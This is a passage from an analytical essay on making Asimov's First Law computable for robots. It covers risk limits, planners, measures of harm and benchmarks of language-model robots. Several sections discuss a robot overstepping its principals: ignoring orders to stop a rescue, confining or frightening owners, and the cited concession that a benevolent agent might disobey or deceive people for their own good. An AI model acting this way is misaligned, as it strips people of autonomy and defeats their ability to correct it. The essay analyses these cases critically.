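Huemer identifies two principles that such limits can violate. The first is that if each of two actions is right whether or not you do the other, doing both is right. The second is the same principle with "wrong" in place of "right". A limit on a prohibition can violate the first, and a limit on a duty to act can violate the second. The First Law contains both a prohibition and a duty to act, so limits on it can violate both principles.

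Suppose the inaction clause requires a robot to interrupt its work for any action with more than a 5% chance of preventing a death, and the robot must otherwise keep working. It could cover two holes, each with an independent 4% chance of preventing a death. The rule forbids covering either hole alone but requires covering both, because covering both has a 7.84% chance of preventing at least one death.

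### Which replies work for a robot

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends limits on risk by basing them on what an individual is entitled to object to. Nobody can object to a risk that falls on somebody else, so the limit applies to each person's risk separately. Each skier's risk is below the limit, so shooting both is allowed. A robot could likewise pass two strangers at a 4% risk to each.

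This reply is much less useful when the same person faces several risks. Lee-Stronach's doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), gives the example of a patient with three illnesses, where each treatment is within the limit but the three together exceed it. Huemer allows that such cases may seem less troubling because they are rarer than cases involving different people, but for a rescue robot they are normal. The e-puck chose a new action every half second, usually with the same proxy human in front of it.

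A limit on the risk to each person can also favor spreading a danger across more people. Huemer's example involves military targets, but the same problem could arise with a robot that has lost its brakes. Suppose it can either steer so that one particular person has a 5.1% chance of being hit, or pick one of 25 people at random and certainly hit them, which gives each person a 4% risk. A 5% limit per person forbids the first option and allows the second, which is worse. Adding a limit on the total risk would prevent this but bring back the conflict between the two 4% actions.

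The limit could instead cover everything the robot does, so that each risky action reduces the risk permitted in later ones. Huemer objects that a jury would then need stronger evidence to convict if its members had already convicted somebody else who might be innocent. Under the same limit, a robot with years of careful service would have to stop working, while a new robot of the same model could do the same job.

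Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, proposes judging each choice separately and allowing any combination of individually allowed choices. He treats the shot that hits both skiers as two choices, provided the marksman could also have shot them one at a time. He accepts that his view gives a counterintuitive answer if the only options are to shoot both or neither.

The proposal is hard to apply to a robot because the programmer determines how often it makes a choice. Suppose that continuing on its course carries a 3% risk in each half second, and that the limit is 5% per choice. A robot that chooses every half second can continue. A robot that chooses once a second faces a 5.91% risk and has to stop, although it would have behaved in the same way as the first. A programmer could bring almost any behaviour within the limit by making the robot choose more often.

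Tarsney also tries to show that a limit need not be arbitrary. He uses stochastic dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. He imagines that he may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a match. Under an absolute duty to keep promises, keeping one ranks above every ordinary outcome and breaking one ranks below them all. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting dominates going to the match. Below 50% it doesn't, because the match is then more likely to produce at least a good afternoon.

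A robot that tolerated a 49% chance of killing someone would be useless as a protector. Tarsney presents 50% as a minimum standard in simple cases and allows stricter rules, so a designer cannot use his argument to choose between thresholds of 5% and 0.5%.

Patrick Hawley's reply, which Lee-Stronach discusses, is to discard every option above the limit and then choose among the rest. An ethical layer that vetoes actions does something similar. Lee-Stronach objects that this may leave no options. In his example, a doctor has to treat 30 patients, each with a 90% chance of responding to one drug and a 10% chance of responding to another, and the wrong drug does harm. Even the safest course, giving everyone the first drug, has about a 96% chance of harming at least one patient. A robot can face the same problem under the inaction clause.

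Huemer proposes giving up infinite priority. If certain harm counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of harm counts with weight p × W. The e-puck's danger values are 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision. If a collision is sure to prevent a fall, the robot should collide with the person when 10p is greater than 4, or when the chance of a fall is above 40%. Two independent 4% risks count twice as much as one, so combining them doesn't cross a limit. But Alvarez and colleagues thought this kind of calculation would satisfy a utilitarian and not the First Law.

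The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that keeps an absolute ban on actions that are certain to kill an innocent person. Killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while the value of saving lives rises towards a ceiling of 100. Saving enough people can therefore justify any risk of killing someone below 10%, but never a certain killing. The designer still has to choose the two numbers, and near the ceiling saving another life adds almost no value. For a robot that rarely has to protect more than a few people, this seems a smaller drawback than never being able to do any work.

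### How much effort is enough

The First Law could also be read as a duty to make a reasonable attempt. The grid-world program is already close to this reading, because its definition of inaction excludes a robot that tries and fails. The program therefore implements an answer to a question that Alvarez and colleagues leave open in their discussion, and its standard is weaker than the certain success they take the Law to require.

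The definition is too lenient in one respect and too strict in another. A robot that took a single step towards the person and then returned to its own work could count as having made an attempt. The e-puck that wavered between two proxy humans until both fell could count as having attempted two rescues. But if somebody standing beside the lava suddenly steps into it, the definition, taken literally, counts the robot as inactive even though it had no time to attempt anything.

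Requiring a "reasonable" attempt does not settle the matter either, because a program needs a standard it can calculate. Lee-Stronach complains that such standards often turn into disguised tautologies, in which a risk is permissible if it is acceptable. One option is to compare the robot's plan with the best plan available on its evidence. A robot that chose a plan with a 60% chance of success when another had 90% did not try hard enough, even if the person survived, while choosing the 90% plan would count as trying hard enough even if the person died. This matches the usual judgement about Jill, who would deserve blame for prescribing drug B even if it turned out to be the cure.

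The comparison needs a starting time. If it starts when the person turns towards the lava, a robot on the far side of the grid can make the best possible attempt with no chance of success. If it starts much earlier, the best plan is always to stand guard, and the robot again gets no work done. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of turning, and standing guard would raise the chance of a rescue from 50% to 90%. Guarding then lowers the person's overall risk of death from 1% to 0.2%. Deciding whether that reduction of 0.8 percentage points is worth an hour of the robot's work requires weights for risk and work, which the word "attempt" doesn't provide.

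Effort also includes finding out what is happening. A robot judged only by its beliefs could escape blame by keeping its camera covered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can instead judge an agent by the evidence available to it, which would count against a robot that could have uncovered its camera. But looking takes time that the robot may need for the rescue.

### Writing a limit into a planner

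Engineers who want to limit risk without banning it can use chance-constrained planning. The planner looks for the plan π that minimises an ordinary cost, such as travel time, subject to

P(someone comes to harm during π) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest acceptable probability. In this invented example, a delivery robot has to pass two people in a corridor. Passing close to either one carries an independent 4% risk, a detour removes that risk, and δ is 5%.

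| Plan | Chance of harming anyone | Time | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to both people | 7.84% | 20 seconds | No |
| Pass close to one and go round the other | 4% | 26 seconds | Yes |
| Go round both | 0% | 32 seconds | Yes |

The planner chooses the middle plan. It never has to classify two actions as allowed separately but forbidden together, because it evaluates only complete plans. If the limit applied to each person instead, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's argument suggests, the planner would choose the fastest plan.

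Calculating the exact risk of a long plan can be difficult, so a planner may divide δ among the steps. The chance that at least one step causes harm is never greater than the sum of the separate risks:

P(harm at any step) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

If the collision risks at each step sum to no more than 5%, the risk for the whole route is at most 5%, even if the risks are not independent. With 20 steps, the planner could allow 0.25% for each, or allow more at a narrow doorway and less in an open hall. Limiting each step without limiting the sum gives a much weaker guarantee. Fisac and colleagues tested a drone that rejected any point with a predicted collision risk above 1%. A hundred independent risks of 1% would give a 63% chance of at least one collision. Neighbouring points on a route are not independent, so the real figure would probably be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the limit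 at each point alone.

The same conflict returns when the robot replans. Suppose it takes the middle plan, gets past the first person safely and then plans again. The first risk is over, so the full 5% limit now applies to the remaining route, and the robot may pass close to the second person too. If it does this every day, it will regularly take the 7.84% risk that it rejected at the start. To prevent this, the program has to keep counting past risks toward the limit even when nobody was hurt, and the designer has to decide whether the total resets after each delivery, each day or never.

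Chance constraints, which limit the probability of harm, suit the injury clause better than the inaction clause. A robot can usually reduce the risk that it creates by slowing down or keeping away. But when a person is already close to the lava, even the best rescue may leave a 30% chance of death, so no plan meets a 5% limit. The planner then returns no plan unless the designer has supplied a fallback, such as choosing the plan with the lowest risk. Always following that rule would stop a robot from ever working, but it does much less damage if it applies only in emergencies.

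The limit is also only as reliable as the estimated probabilities. In the earlier example of a person who might switch goals, the estimated danger after one step towards the lava was 9% or 35%, depending on how likely the designer had assumed a switch to be. With a limit of 20%, a robot using the lower estimate would carry on with its work, while a robot using the higher one would start a rescue, although both had seen the same step.

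## Restricting people in order to keep them safe

The easiest way to meet a limit on the risk of harm is to stop people from doing anything risky. Alvarez and colleagues describe this as the second drawback of the First Law, after its failure to allow for chance. A robot could keep its owners safe by not letting them leave the house, or by scaring them into staying in. A very intelligent robot might persuade them never to go out. Alvarez and colleagues say that nobody would buy such a robot, but its behavior would not break the Law, because the Law does not name loss of autonomy as a harm.

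In the false alarm on the grid, the danger threshold made the robot stop someone who was only passing the lava. This is a minor case of restricting a person needlessly. A strict reading of the First Law makes the problem worse, because a robot that puts the law before everything else has to lock a person indoors if a walk is even slightly riskier than staying home.

### Ordering the robot to stop

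Alvarez and colleagues argue that ordering the robot to open the door would not help the owner, because the Second Law, which requires robots to obey people, gives way to the First. If the robot believes that a person is in danger, it will also believe that calling off the rescue would let them come to harm, so it will ignore the order.

The exception therefore depends on the robot's belief, even when that belief is wrong. A person most needs the override during a false alarm, but that is when the robot's mistaken belief requires it to refuse. The NAO experiments did not test this case because their proxy human never ordered the robot to call off a rescue.

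A robot could instead treat the order as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will walk into the lava. Suppose also that 80% of people on a safe route would tell it to get out of the way, but only 20% of those about to walk in would. After hearing the order, the robot should lower its estimate to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

A robot with a 5% limit would then step aside. A robot that allows no risk at all would still stand in the way.

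### Counting autonomy as harm

Alvarez and colleagues consider widening the definition of harm to include psychological harm and anything else a person perceives as harm, which would make autonomy, privacy and fairness special cases. But they point out that one person may feel restricted by an action that another welcomes as help. Users would therefore have to specify part of the Law themselves, and the Law would lose the simplicity and universality that made it attractive.

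A program could represent this with one adjustable number. The e-puck's designers gave a fall a danger value of 10. If being stopped needlessly has a value of 1 and the robot weighs harms by their probability, it should block a person when the chance of a fall is above about 9%. If a person minds being stopped more and sets that value to 3, the threshold rises to about 23%. This is easy to compute, but two people walking side by side with different settings would get different protection, and a visitor might have no setting.

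The wider definition also creates conflicts within the First Law. On the grid, blocking a person never counted as injury, so the two clauses could not conflict. If obstruction counts as harm, a robot that blocks someone breaks the injury clause, while one that stands aside may break the inaction clause. Asimov's order of priority ranks the three Laws but does not rank harms under the same Law. Privacy adds another conflict, because tracking people closely helps a robot predict their movements and obstruct fewer of them.

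The inaction clause would also become much more demanding. If loss of autonomy is a harm, a robot may not stand by while one person restricts another. Read literally, the Law could require it to free a child whose father is holding her back from a pond.

### Measuring a person's options

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, try to avoid defining harm in words. They use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses:

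E(r) = max I(A; S′ | r)

Here r is the state of the world, A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information between A and S′, the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions. Information theorists call this channel capacity, because it is also the most information that a noisy line can carry.

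If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Suppose a person on open ground can move one tile or stand still on each turn. In two turns they can reach 13 tiles, so their empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A dead person can't affect anything, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Random results also reduce empowerment, because they give the agent less control.

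Salge and Polani define three versions, which they present as rough counterparts of the Laws:

| Quantity the robot maximises | Influence it measures | Nearest Law |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions on the person's sensors | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions on the robot's sensors | Second |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions on the robot's sensors | Third |

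In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. A robot that maximised human empowerment would therefore block the beam without any rule about lasers. It would also avoid standing right beside the person, where it would be in their way. But it has a reason to block the laser only when the person is close enough to pass it within the period over which empowerment is calculated.

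For their counterpart to the Second Law, Salge and Polani simulated a robot that copies a person's movements whenever the person is in view. Transfer empowerment was highest where the robot could see the person clearly from outside its safety shutdown distance. People could learn to steer such a robot with gestures, but this is much less than a right to call off a rescue.

Salge and Polani also describe a computer game in which two enemies threaten a player and a computer-controlled companion. Using a weighted sum of empowerment measures, the companion first escaped its own death, then rescued the player, and finally defended itself. The player suffered minor damage in the meantime. This breaks the order of the Laws, but they argue that losing a little health may be worth it to keep a companion.

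Whether empowerment would keep the robot from locking its owner in depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose the owner is in the middle of a locked room five tiles square. Within two turns, they can reach the same 13 tiles as on open ground, so the lock doesn't reduce their empowerment. Within ten turns, they can reach only 25 tiles instead of 221, and their empowerment falls from 7.8 bits to 4.6. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation. Looking further ahead takes far more computation, because with five choices per turn there are 25 sequences of two actions and almost 10 million sequences of ten.

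Even with a long horizon, measuring empowerment would not reveal the other two methods of keeping people indoors. Empowerment measures what a person could do, including things they would never choose. An owner who is too frightened to go out, or whom the robot has persuaded to stay in, can still open the door, so their empowerment is unchanged. If staying in makes the owner less likely to die, the robot has a reason to frighten them.

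The designer also has to choose which of the person's senses to model. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot protects their mobility and ignores everything else they care about. The designer has to weight the three measures too, because under a strict ranking the robot would in practice maximise only human empowerment. Salge and Polani conjecture that, with a long enough horizon, a robot maximising human empowerment would protect itself and respond to people without separate goals for either. Their proof-of-principle simulations do not test this.

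### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the word "harm" and define it by comparison. An action harms a person to the extent that they would have been better off if the agent had taken a default action instead:

h = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U is an outcome's value to the person. The benefit of an action is the same sum with the two values swapped.

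A disease that kills half of untreated patients illustrates the definition. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only the second kills people who would have recovered untreated. They make up 10% of all patients, or half of those the treatment kills.

Another of their examples resembles the overprotective robot. Alice invests $80, hoping for a return of about $100, and her AI assistant can multiply the investment, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises all uncertainty never adds the $10. If it is averse enough to risk, it reduces or cancels her investment, because it treats market losses like losses it has caused. An assistant that penalises only the harm it causes never reduces her expected return.

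Suppose that reaching the goal freely is worth 1 to a person, being stopped by the robot is worth 0.9, and falling into lava is worth 0. If the default is for the robot to carry on with its own work, then under the definition a false alarm causes harm of 0.1, and a successful rescue causes no harm and a benefit of 0.9. But a robot that carries on while somebody walks into the lava has also caused no harm, because it has taken the default action. With this default, the definition therefore leaves out the First Law's inaction clause.

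Making "stop the person" the default restores the First Law's inaction clause. Letting the person fall now counts as a harm of 0.9, while stopping someone who was in no danger counts as none. Richens and colleagues illustrate the choice of default with a set of golf clubs. Alice does not harm Bob by failing to give him clubs as a present, but she does harm him if she is a shop clerk who fails to hand over clubs he has paid for. Similarly, a lifeguard robot and a delivery robot could reasonably have different defaults because they have different duties.

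The choice of default has a large effect on a cautious robot. Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty λ × h from the value of each outcome. If λ is 9 and the default is to let people carry on, the robot should stop a person only when the chance of a fall is above 53%. If the default is to stop people, it should do so whenever the chance is above 1.1%.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of well-being, d. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

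- The outcome is worth less to them than d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is "strict" if that alternative also would not actually have led to something worse. The test for causation may hold other facts fixed, as in their example of a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If we hold fixed that Bob never hit the other vehicle, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, because without it he would actually have had a worse crash.

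A rescue on the grid has the same structure. Using the earlier values, the two approaches give these verdicts:

| Event | Default action: carry on | Default action: stop the person | Default well-being: 1 | Default well-being: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops a safe person | Harm of 0.1 | No harm | Strict harm | No harm |
| The robot stops a person who would have fallen | No harm | No harm | Harm, but not strict | No harm |
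| The robot could have stopped a fall but carried on | No harm | Harm of 0.9 | Strict harm | Strict harm |

A default well-being of 1 suits the First Law best because it is the only setting here that counts both errors as harms. It also counts every successful rescue as a harm, though one the robot could justify. Setting the default at 0.9 means deciding that people have no right to walk about unobstructed.

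The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Bob says he could have steered round the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, a robot that blocks someone may have strictly harmed them if a shout would have been enough. This harm goes undetected if the designer leaves warnings out of the model.

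Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines, and so takes the default action, could never count as harming a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes implies harm where there is none and is too hard to compute except in simple models. A further difficulty for a robot is that both definitions are applied after the event. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion to the causal analysis, extends it to probabilities and amounts of harm, but a robot would still have to estimate the chance that the person was going to fall.

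### A preference about another agent's harm

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, define harm from the point of view of the person who suffers it. They use active inference, a theory in which an agent's model of the world also contains its preferences, and it acts to make its experience fit the model. Harm is then

harm = −log P(d)

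where P(d) is the probability that the person's own model gives to what they are experiencing. An experience with a probability of 50% scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6.

The First Law becomes a preference of the robot for low values of this quantity in somebody else. The robot chooses the action a that minimises

G(a) = D[P(H | a, e) ‖ P(H | e)] + E[−log P(o | H, e)]

where H is the person's harm, e is the robot's evidence so far, and o is what it will observe. The first term measures how far the harm that the robot predicts is from the distribution it prefers, which a designer would concentrate on low harm. The second is large if the robot's observations will reveal little about how the person is doing, so the robot has a reason to ask.

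This definition can count a false alarm as harm without a separate entry for autonomy, because someone who expects to cross the room and finds a robot in the way has an experience that fits their model badly. It also allows for differences between people. But an owner whom the robot has kept indoors for years may come to expect confinement, and the measured harm could then fall even though the owner is still confined.

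Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn obedience, since ignoring an order usually causes harm as they define it. But they acknowledge that it would disobey an explicit order if doing so made people better off, and that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good. They suggest limiting the robot's power to intervene until it understands people well enough. The proposal is only a mathematical sketch, and building such a robot would first require agents that can learn how other agents model the world.

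### When people would want to be stopped

Most people about to step into a hole they haven't noticed would want somebody to stop them. John Stuart Mill, who defended individual freedom in *On Liberty* (1859), thought it acceptable to seize a person about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them. The person does not want to fall into the river, so holding them back does not go against their wishes. The caregiving robot that moved towards an unseen ball protected people in this position. Da Costa and colleagues likewise say it may be desirable to protect people from events they cannot foresee but would care about when they happened.

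Restricting people can also be defended on grounds of freedom, since stopping someone may delay them by a few seconds, whereas death takes away every later choice. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now in order to prevent greater damage later. But this argument alone could also justify the locked door, since an owner who never goes out may live longer and have more choices in total.

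Mill's conditions separate the two cases better. The person at the bridge does not know about the danger and there is no time to tell them, while an owner setting out for a walk knows that roads are dangerous and has time to hear a warning. The researchers in "Little Lost Robot" also knew about the radiation and had accepted a short exposure, so the robots that rushed in to save them were overruling their choice. A robot that has time could therefore warn an adult and let them decide. A warning would not be enough for a small child, who may not understand it.

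It is unclear how much protection people would accept. Weld and Etzioni's warning that vigilance would annoy users was a guess. Later studies of helpful robots involved assistance with a task or a brief detour, so they provide little evidence about how people would react to a robot that held a door shut.

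## The First Law as written instructions for language-model robots

Some robots now plan with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage. The model receives an order, a description or picture of the scene, and a list of things the robot can do, and it outputs the next step in words. A designer can give such a planner the First Law by typing it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Researchers call a written set of such rules a constitution.

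When the First Law is given to a language model as written instructions, nobody has to define harm in code. In the grid world of Alvarez and colleagues, harm meant a person moving into a dangerous tile. A language model relies on what it has learned about how people use the word. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The grid robot could not represent this danger unless a programmer had foreseen it. Jindal and colleagues gave language models 319 written scenarios of this kind, and the three strongest models picked the right type of injury from four choices 92.3% of the time on average.

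The drawback is that designers have no definition of harm to inspect. Anyone who reads the grid robot's code can see that it doesn't count obstruction as harm. To find out whether a language model counts a locked door as harm, a designer has to test it on many cases involving doors, and the results may change with a different model or a reworded prompt. The evidence about these robots therefore comes mostly from tests and depends heavily on which cases the tests include.

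### Three places to put a rule

In *TrustAgent*, Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024) built Asimov's Laws into a constitution for software agents that do household, financial, medical, cooking and chemistry tasks. They added his later "Zeroth Law", which protects humanity as a whole. They doubted that the Laws would be enough, because they might be too abstract to guide a model in a particular decision and because "harm" and "humanity" can mean many things. So they also wrote more specific rules, such as one requiring agents to dispense medicines in childproof containers.

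The rules enter at three stages:

1. Before planning, further training adjusts the model itself. The training material consists of questions and answers about each rule, and of earlier plans with criticisms attached.
2. During planning, a search program finds the five rules most relevant to the order and the plan so far, and adds them to the prompt. It repeats this at every step.
3. After the model proposes a step, and before the agent carries it out, a second language model checks the step against those rules. If it finds a violation, it explains the problem and asks for a revision. If the planner keeps making the same mistake, the system stops.

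The second stage can leave out the First Law. If five rules about dosage and packaging rank above the Law, neither the planner nor the checker receives it.

GPT-4 scored each plan for safety from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk), and for helpfulness on a similar scale. These are the averages over the five types of task, for models that are now several generations old:

| Model | Safety without the rules | Safety with the rules | Helpfulness without | Helpfulness with |
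|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.15 | 2.56 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.22 | 2.02 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Claude 2 | 1.83 | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Claude Instant | 1.45 | 2.39 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Mixtral | 1.33 | 2.44 | 1.24 | 1.56 |

Average safety and average helpfulness rose for every model, with exceptions on particular types of task. On household tasks, for example, GPT-4's safety score rose from 1.80 to 2.57, but its helpfulness score fell from 1.90 to 1.24.

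Hua and colleagues also tested the stages separately. The extra training, which they could apply only to GPT-3.5, made no significant difference. On medical tasks, putting rules in the prompt raised GPT-4's safety score from 2.65 to 2.94, while using only the checker lowered it to 2.40. The checker helped weaker models much more, raising GPT-3.5 from 0.76 to 2.04. It seems that stating the rules is mostly enough for a strong model, but a weak model needs its output checked for mistakes.

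These results are weak evidence about Asimov's Laws in particular, because no version of the experiment tested the Laws or the specific rules alone. The experiment had only 70 tasks, and GPT-4 simulated the tools, served as the checker and awarded the scores. Stopping also satisfies only the injury clause, since a robot that stops would not get a child out of a pond.

### Asimov's Laws against longer constitutions

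Two projects at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind compared the Laws with other constitutions. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) prompted a language model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, when a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation, the decision in the story, and good and bad alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. The model also wrote thousands of rules that would have prevented the bad decisions.

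Three people labelled a small part of this material, 51 questions from six works, one of which was "Runaround". The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received a constitution and had to classify each answer as a violation or not. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Answers that matched the human labels | Share |
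|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 79.4% |
| One line: do what is best for humanity | 30 | 172 | 91.0% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 172 | 91.0% |
| Three Laws after one automatic revision | 650 | 181 | 95.8% |
| A version of the Hippocratic Oath | 1,860 | 177 | 93.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 17,232 | 171 | 90.5% |
| 128 generated rules after ten revisions | 309,457 | 173 | 91.5% |

The Three Laws scored the same as a single line that names no particular duty, and a constitution more than 800 times as long got one more answer right. For comparison, 21.2% of the machines' decisions in the original stories matched what people wanted.

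In the automatic revision, a language model lists ethical problems with a rule and rewrites the rule to fix them. After one round, the Three Laws had the highest score in the table, with nine more correct answers than the original. This may be partly luck. A score near 91% on 189 answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and Sermanet and colleagues tried 182 constitutions, so a few were likely to score well by chance. Ten rounds of revision on a version that included the Zeroth Law produced only one more correct answer.

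The improvement over having no constitution is also smaller than it looks. Without one, Gemini could not classify answers as violations, so it classified them as desirable or undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question. The similar scores for very different constitutions suggest that the model's training accounts for most of the result. The model also generated the questions from stories in its training data. Sermanet and colleagues left out every answer that divided the raters, which removed many of the hard cases.

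The errors are more informative about the inaction clause. For one long generated constitution, Sermanet and colleagues examined all 12 answers that disagreed with the human labels. In at least three of them, the model classified a delay or a decision not to act as a violation, although the raters had accepted it. In one of these, a robot protects itself by putting off fetching a chemical element, much like Speedy in "Runaround". Sermanet and colleagues think the model may have been right in that case, since the delay might cost lives. Three answers are too few to establish a pattern, but a robot with the same tendency would intervene more readily than people want.

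The second project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a much larger collection based on images from real settings and hospital injury reports. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used text and image generators to turn this material into about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Constitutions derived from science fiction were again among the best performers, which suggests that their rules are useful outside fiction. This isn't fully independent evidence, however, because the benchmark includes the science-fiction questions.

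Letting a model revise the First Law can also change the moral theory behind it. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, one automatic revision turned the Law into an instruction to minimise harm. A robot can follow that instruction when every option carries some risk, which is not true of the original. But the instruction also permits a small harm that prevents a larger one, so it is closer to the weighing of harms that Huemer recommends than to an absolute prohibition.

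### Naming the last moment to step in

Most of these questions are about whether an action is acceptable. The successor to the ASIMOV benchmark, by Jindal and colleagues, also covers when a robot would have to act. Jindal and colleagues used a video generator to turn hospital injury reports into realistic clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The model has to name the last moment when intervening could have prevented the injury. Five people answered the same question for each clip, and only clips on which the five answers were close together were kept.

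Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the human answer by 0.75 seconds on average, and by no more than half a second in 56% of clips. A person walking at a metre a second covers less than one large step in 0.75 seconds. This test is the closest of the Google DeepMind tests to the inaction clause, and the result is fairly good for a model from 2025.

The task is easier than a rescue in two ways. First, the model receives a finished clip, so it can work backwards from the accident instead of predicting it. Second, each clip has one correct answer for the last useful moment, whereas in a rescue that moment depends on where the robot is. On the grid, a robot four moves from the tile it has to block must set off earlier than one standing beside it.

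The models also recognised dangers less accurately in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Even in text, they were worse at judging what to do about a danger than at recognising it. Given a scenario and a proposed action, the best models correctly identified the action's effect on the risk about 74% of the time and the severity of the remaining risk 66%. A robot following the inaction clause needs to judge both, because an intervention can make things worse.

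### The cost of a slow answer

A robot's surroundings keep changing while a language model works out the robot's next step. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having eight models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, steer a robot through a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles, slippery surfaces and traffic signals. A run counted as safe only if the robot reached its destination without a collision, hazard or traffic violation.

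In the most crowded version, Xu and colleagues compared a simulator that paused while the model computed with one that kept running:

| | Simulator pauses | Simulator keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |

With 288 runs in each condition, 0.7% is two runs. When the simulator kept running, about 84% of the collisions happened while the robot was waiting for the model's answer. People might step around a stationary robot more often than the simulated pedestrians did, so the collision count may be higher than it would be on a real street. But collisions during the robot's own actions also nearly doubled, from 3.31 to 6.38 per run. The instructions for the two conditions differed slightly, and the robot took shorter steps when the simulator kept running.

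When the models had more time to reason, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run, and no run was safe. Raising Fable's reasoning effort above medium increased its average response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, but each decision brought the robot only 19 centimetres further along its route than before.

Even a 5.8-second response is too slow when a person changes course near a hazard. Suppose a person who walks one tile a second turns towards lava six tiles away. The robot observes the first step and sends the scene to the model. By the time the answer arrives, the person has taken five more steps and is in the lava, regardless of where the robot was standing. A designer could reduce the delay by having the language model identify hazards in advance and leaving the rescue to a faster program.

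In this simulator, a model trained on recorded runs, with rewards for progress and penalties for unsafe events, had 8.9 times fewer collisions per 100 metres than one that relied on instructions in its prompt.

### Inaction and changes of mind in the tests

*RT-Safe* measures only what the robot does on its way to its own destination. It has no one to rescue, so it covers a version of the injury clause and leaves out the inaction clause. The other tests cover inaction to different degrees:

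| Test | What the model does | Does it cover the inaction clause? | Can the person respond to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrustAgent* | Plans tasks with simulated tools | Only as omitted precautions in the agent's own task | Not physically |
| *SciFi-Benchmark* | Classifies written decisions | In some questions | No |
| ASIMOV benchmark | Judges single situations | In some questions | No |
| Its successor, video part | Names the last moment to intervene | Yes, but the robot never intervenes | No |
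| *RT-Safe* | Steers a robot through a city | No | Pedestrians move, but rescue is not part of the task |

As of October 2026, none of these five tests is designed to measure what happens when a person changes their intention during the task. A system could therefore score highly on any of them and still fail in the way Alvarez and colleagues described, when somebody on a safe path turns towards danger.

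Simulated people who react would bring a test closer to that situation. *LUDIUS* (2026) uses a language model to play the residents of a household, who respond to what the robot says and does. In one example, the robot can put a cup away and offer fruit instead, which leads to a protest, or hand the cup to Lily, a resident, who takes it without speaking. Such a test could measure whether people accept being protected, as well as whether the robot recognises a danger. Testing a change of mind would also require residents who turn towards a hazard for their own reasons.

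The timing would also have to be realistic. *ReactHuman* (2026) tests quick decisions in dangerous situations, but Xu and colleagues point out that it freezes the simulation while the model decides. A late turn would matter much less under those conditions.

All these scores come from text, pictures, video or simulation, so they measure how well a model applies a rule to a prepared scene. A physical robot also has to find the person with its own sensors, reach them without falling over, and persuade them to stop.

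### A formal checker between the model and the robot

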